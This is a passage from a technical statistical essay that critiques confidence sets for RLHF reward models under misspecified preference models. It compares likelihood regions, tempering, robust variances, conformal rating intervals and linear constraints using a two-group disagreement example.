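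In 2,000 simulated datasets at each sample size, the 95% intervals for the weights contained the true values 95.8% of the time with 200 comparisons, 94.8% with 400 and 95.2% with 600. Their average width fell from 2.55 to 1.26 as the number of comparisons grew. Half of the simulated annotators had a negative scale, so the method handled a lot of disagreement. But the data came from the same model that Liu and colleagues fitted, so these results confirm the calculations but don't test whether people choose as the model assumes.

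The scale cannot represent the two groups in the example. A negative scale for the second group would reverse its preference between B and C as well as between A and B, but both groups prefer C to B. Even if the model is correct, the labels don't determine which annotators are reliable, because reversing the sign of every reward and every scale leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Liu and colleagues resolve this by assuming that part of the scale function is known in advance, and this assumption determines whose preferences count as mistakes.

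The paper's test for whether one response is better than another has a separate problem. It adds the variances of the two estimated rewards, on the grounds that the responses come from different language models. But both estimates use the same fitted weights, so their errors are related even if the responses are not. If two responses have exactly opposite features, the true variance of the difference is twice what the formula gives. The paper also gives a formula for dependent responses, which produces a wider interval and avoids this underestimate.

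### Larger tolerances and tempered likelihoods

The simplest remedy is to raise the tolerance ζ. In the example with equal numbers of each pair, the average of the groups' rewards falls short of the best fit by 0.0226 per comparison. Keeping that average in the set requires a tolerance of at least 679 after 30,000 comparisons and 6,790 after 300,000, plus an allowance for noise. The tolerance has to grow in proportion to the sample size because the error per comparison stays the same.

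With this fixed tolerance per comparison, A's lead over B ranges from about −0.3 to 0.9 and C's from 0.05 to 1.3, regardless of the number of labels. The set contains the average reward function, but only because we calculated the tolerance from the groups' true rewards. A developer would have to assume a limit on the error, and the perfect fits in the last table show that the error may not be detectable from the data.

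No useful tolerance would include the groups' own reward functions. They fall short of the maximum by 0.74 and 1.00 per comparison, whereas a function that scores all three options equally falls short by only 0.026. Any plausible set large enough to represent the groups' disagreement would therefore also include that equal-scoring function and a vast range of other rewards.

Tempering raises the likelihood to a power w between 0 and 1, which multiplies every log-likelihood shortfall by w. For a likelihood region around the MLE, this is the same as replacing ζ with ζ/w. At w = 0.1, the average reward function stays in the set for about 440 comparisons of each pair instead of 44. Tempering only delays its exclusion unless w falls in proportion to 1/n.

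Kirschner and colleagues describe robustness to a wrong model as a common reason for tempering, and they construct confidence sequences from tempered ratios. As with the down-weighting of early observations, coverage still holds, but with slack. They remove this slack by dividing each factor by its mean under the candidate being tested, which can make the set smaller. But the proof assumes that one candidate gives the true label probabilities when it calculates that mean. The theorem therefore guarantees coverage only when a true parameter exists, so it does not establish the robustness to a wrong model that often motivates tempering.

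### Coverage of the closest reward

One can also accept the closest reward function as the target and require only that the confidence set contain it with the stated probability. The standard statistical tool for this is a robust variance, often called the sandwich formula, which estimates the noise in the slope of the log-likelihood from the data instead of deriving it from the model.

This matters most when each person supplies many labels. Suppose 100 people, drawn at random from the two groups, each compare A with B ten times. The likelihood treats the 1,000 labels as independent, which gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points for the proportion preferring A. But almost all the variation comes from which people took part, so the true standard error is 4.8 points. A robust variance that groups labels by person would recover the true standard error in large samples. For a single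 difference, this correction is equivalent to raising the tolerance from 1.92 to about 18.

About 95% of the time, the corrected interval contains the reward that the MLE would reach if people kept comparing pairs in the same proportions. It still narrows to a lead of 0.29 for A if people compare the three pairs equally often, and to 0.92 if they compare only A–C and B–C.

Kirschner and colleagues prove exact coverage of the closest member at every sample size for some misspecified classes. They use the same sequential construction as before but require the class to be convex: if one member predicts choice probabilities p and another predicts q, some member must predict each weighted average of p and q. The likelihood ratio of any member to the closest one then has mean at most 1 under the true distribution, even though neither is correct, so Ville's inequality applies.

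The Bradley-Terry class is not convex, since averaging the two groups' predictions gives 50%, 73% and 52%, which no single reward function can predict together. The proof fails here because the likelihood ratio of the second group's reward function to the pooled fit has a mean of about 1.022 per comparison when people compare the three pairs equally often. After 1,000 comparisons, the mean of the product of these ratios is more than two billion, so Ville's inequality gives no useful bound.

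A developer could make the class convex by including all mixtures of Bradley-Terry models. The theorem would then cover the closest mixture, but most members of the class would be preference functions that no single reward function could produce. A planner that maximises reward could not use such a set directly, although methods that plan with preferences, like P3O, could.

Kirschner and colleagues also allow the assumed noise distribution to have the wrong shape, provided that the class contains the correct mean and the noise satisfies a limit on large deviations. This helps with numerical ratings, but it doesn't protect against a wrong choice probability when there are two possible labels, because the mean is then the preference probability and determines the whole distribution.

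### Intervals for ratings

Conformal prediction avoids a choice model by checking a predictor against held-out data. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply it to reward models trained on numerical ratings. Their model predicts a series of quantiles for each response's rating, which divide the possible ratings into equally probable bins. For each held-out rating, they find the smallest number of adjacent bins that includes the rating, considering only the narrowest block of each size. They then take the number that is enough for 90% of the held-out ratings, and the interval for each new response is its narrowest block of that many bins.

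These intervals contain at least 90% of new ratings on average, whatever the true distribution, as long as the new and held-out ratings are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This condition fails when a policy in training starts to write unfamiliar responses, which is when a developer most needs the intervals. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift may make the intervals unreliable.

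The interval also covers the next rating rather than a true or average reward. Suppose people in the two groups rated A at their own rewards, 4 and −4. An interval that contains 90% of those ratings must include both values, however many ratings the developer collects. It would show the disagreement, which the likelihood region does not show, but its width would not measure how well we know the average. Pan and colleagues also give a large-sample guarantee for each response separately, but it assumes that the distribution of ratings has a single peak, so it doesn't apply here.

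They tested the method on three datasets, measuring prediction accuracy on the half of the responses with the narrowest intervals. The share of variance explained was 0.543 on HelpSteer, 0.794 on UltraFeedback and 0.985 on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 0.527, 0.770 and 0.955 for the best alternatives. Each method's own intervals determined its half, so part of the difference may come from which responses were included. They don't report how often the intervals contained the rating. They claim less reward hacking in the abstract, but they only tested reward models and left tests of policy training to future work.

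### Linear constraints

Kim and colleagues replace the likelihood with a limit on each comparison. Their set contains every reward function, with values between −1 and 1, that satisfies

r(rejected option) − r(preferred option) ≤ ε for every recorded label.

The slack ε is in units of reward and applies to each comparison separately, so one label can exclude a reward function that fits all the others. The set is convex and easy to search, and defining it requires no assumption about how often people make mistakes.

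But the constraints also ignore how often people prefer each option. Once a pair has labels in both directions, they require its reward difference to lie between −ε and ε. A 70–30 split therefore gives the same set as a 30–70 split. If ε is negative, which forces a gap between the winner and the loser, a single contradictory label makes the set empty. In the two-group example, the constraints would soon treat all three pairs alike and discard everyone's preference for C over B.

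Kim and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that a new label from the same source violates the constraint, but they do not claim coverage of a true reward. With 1,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, the bound is 3.9%. It has no term for the size of the reward class, so it can be relied on only for a reward function chosen before seeing the labels. For example, if people have compared 1,000 of a million unrelated pairs, the set includes reward functions that satisfy every recorded constraint but rank nearly all the remaining pairs wrongly.

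In simulations with ten states and two actions, repeated 200 times at each sample size, the constraint method's error fell faster than the pessimistic MLE's as the sample size grew. The simulated people always preferred the trajectory with the higher total reward, so the constraints never conflicted. The result supports using constraints when labels are nearly error-free, but human preference data usually contain contradictions.

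### A wrong region as a stress test

Someone who doubts the choice model might still defend the plausible set as a stress test, because a plan that does well under many reward functions that fit the data is probably safer than one optimised against a single fit. Pessimistic methods such as PET and P3O resisted over-optimisation in experiments, even though nobody had shown that their implied sets contained the true reward. On this view, ζ sets the severity of the test, and the developer can choose its value based on results.

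If a developer sets ζ by trial and error, a label such as "95%" has no meaning, and ζ does not show how likely the plan is to fail. A tolerance from one of the coverage formulas is no better if the formula's assumptions are false. The test can also check for the wrong errors. With 10,000 comparisons of each pair in the example, it covers only leads for A over B between 0.25 and 0.33, and so leaves out the possibility that A is worse. More data make the test milder but do not reduce the model's error.

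The defence is stronger when data are scarce. With 100 comparisons of each pair, sampling error allows A's lead to be as low as −0.12, so the set includes reward functions that rank A and B equally. For a stress test on a large dataset, it would work better to keep the tolerance per comparison constant, or to fit a reward to each known group separately and test the plan against all of them.
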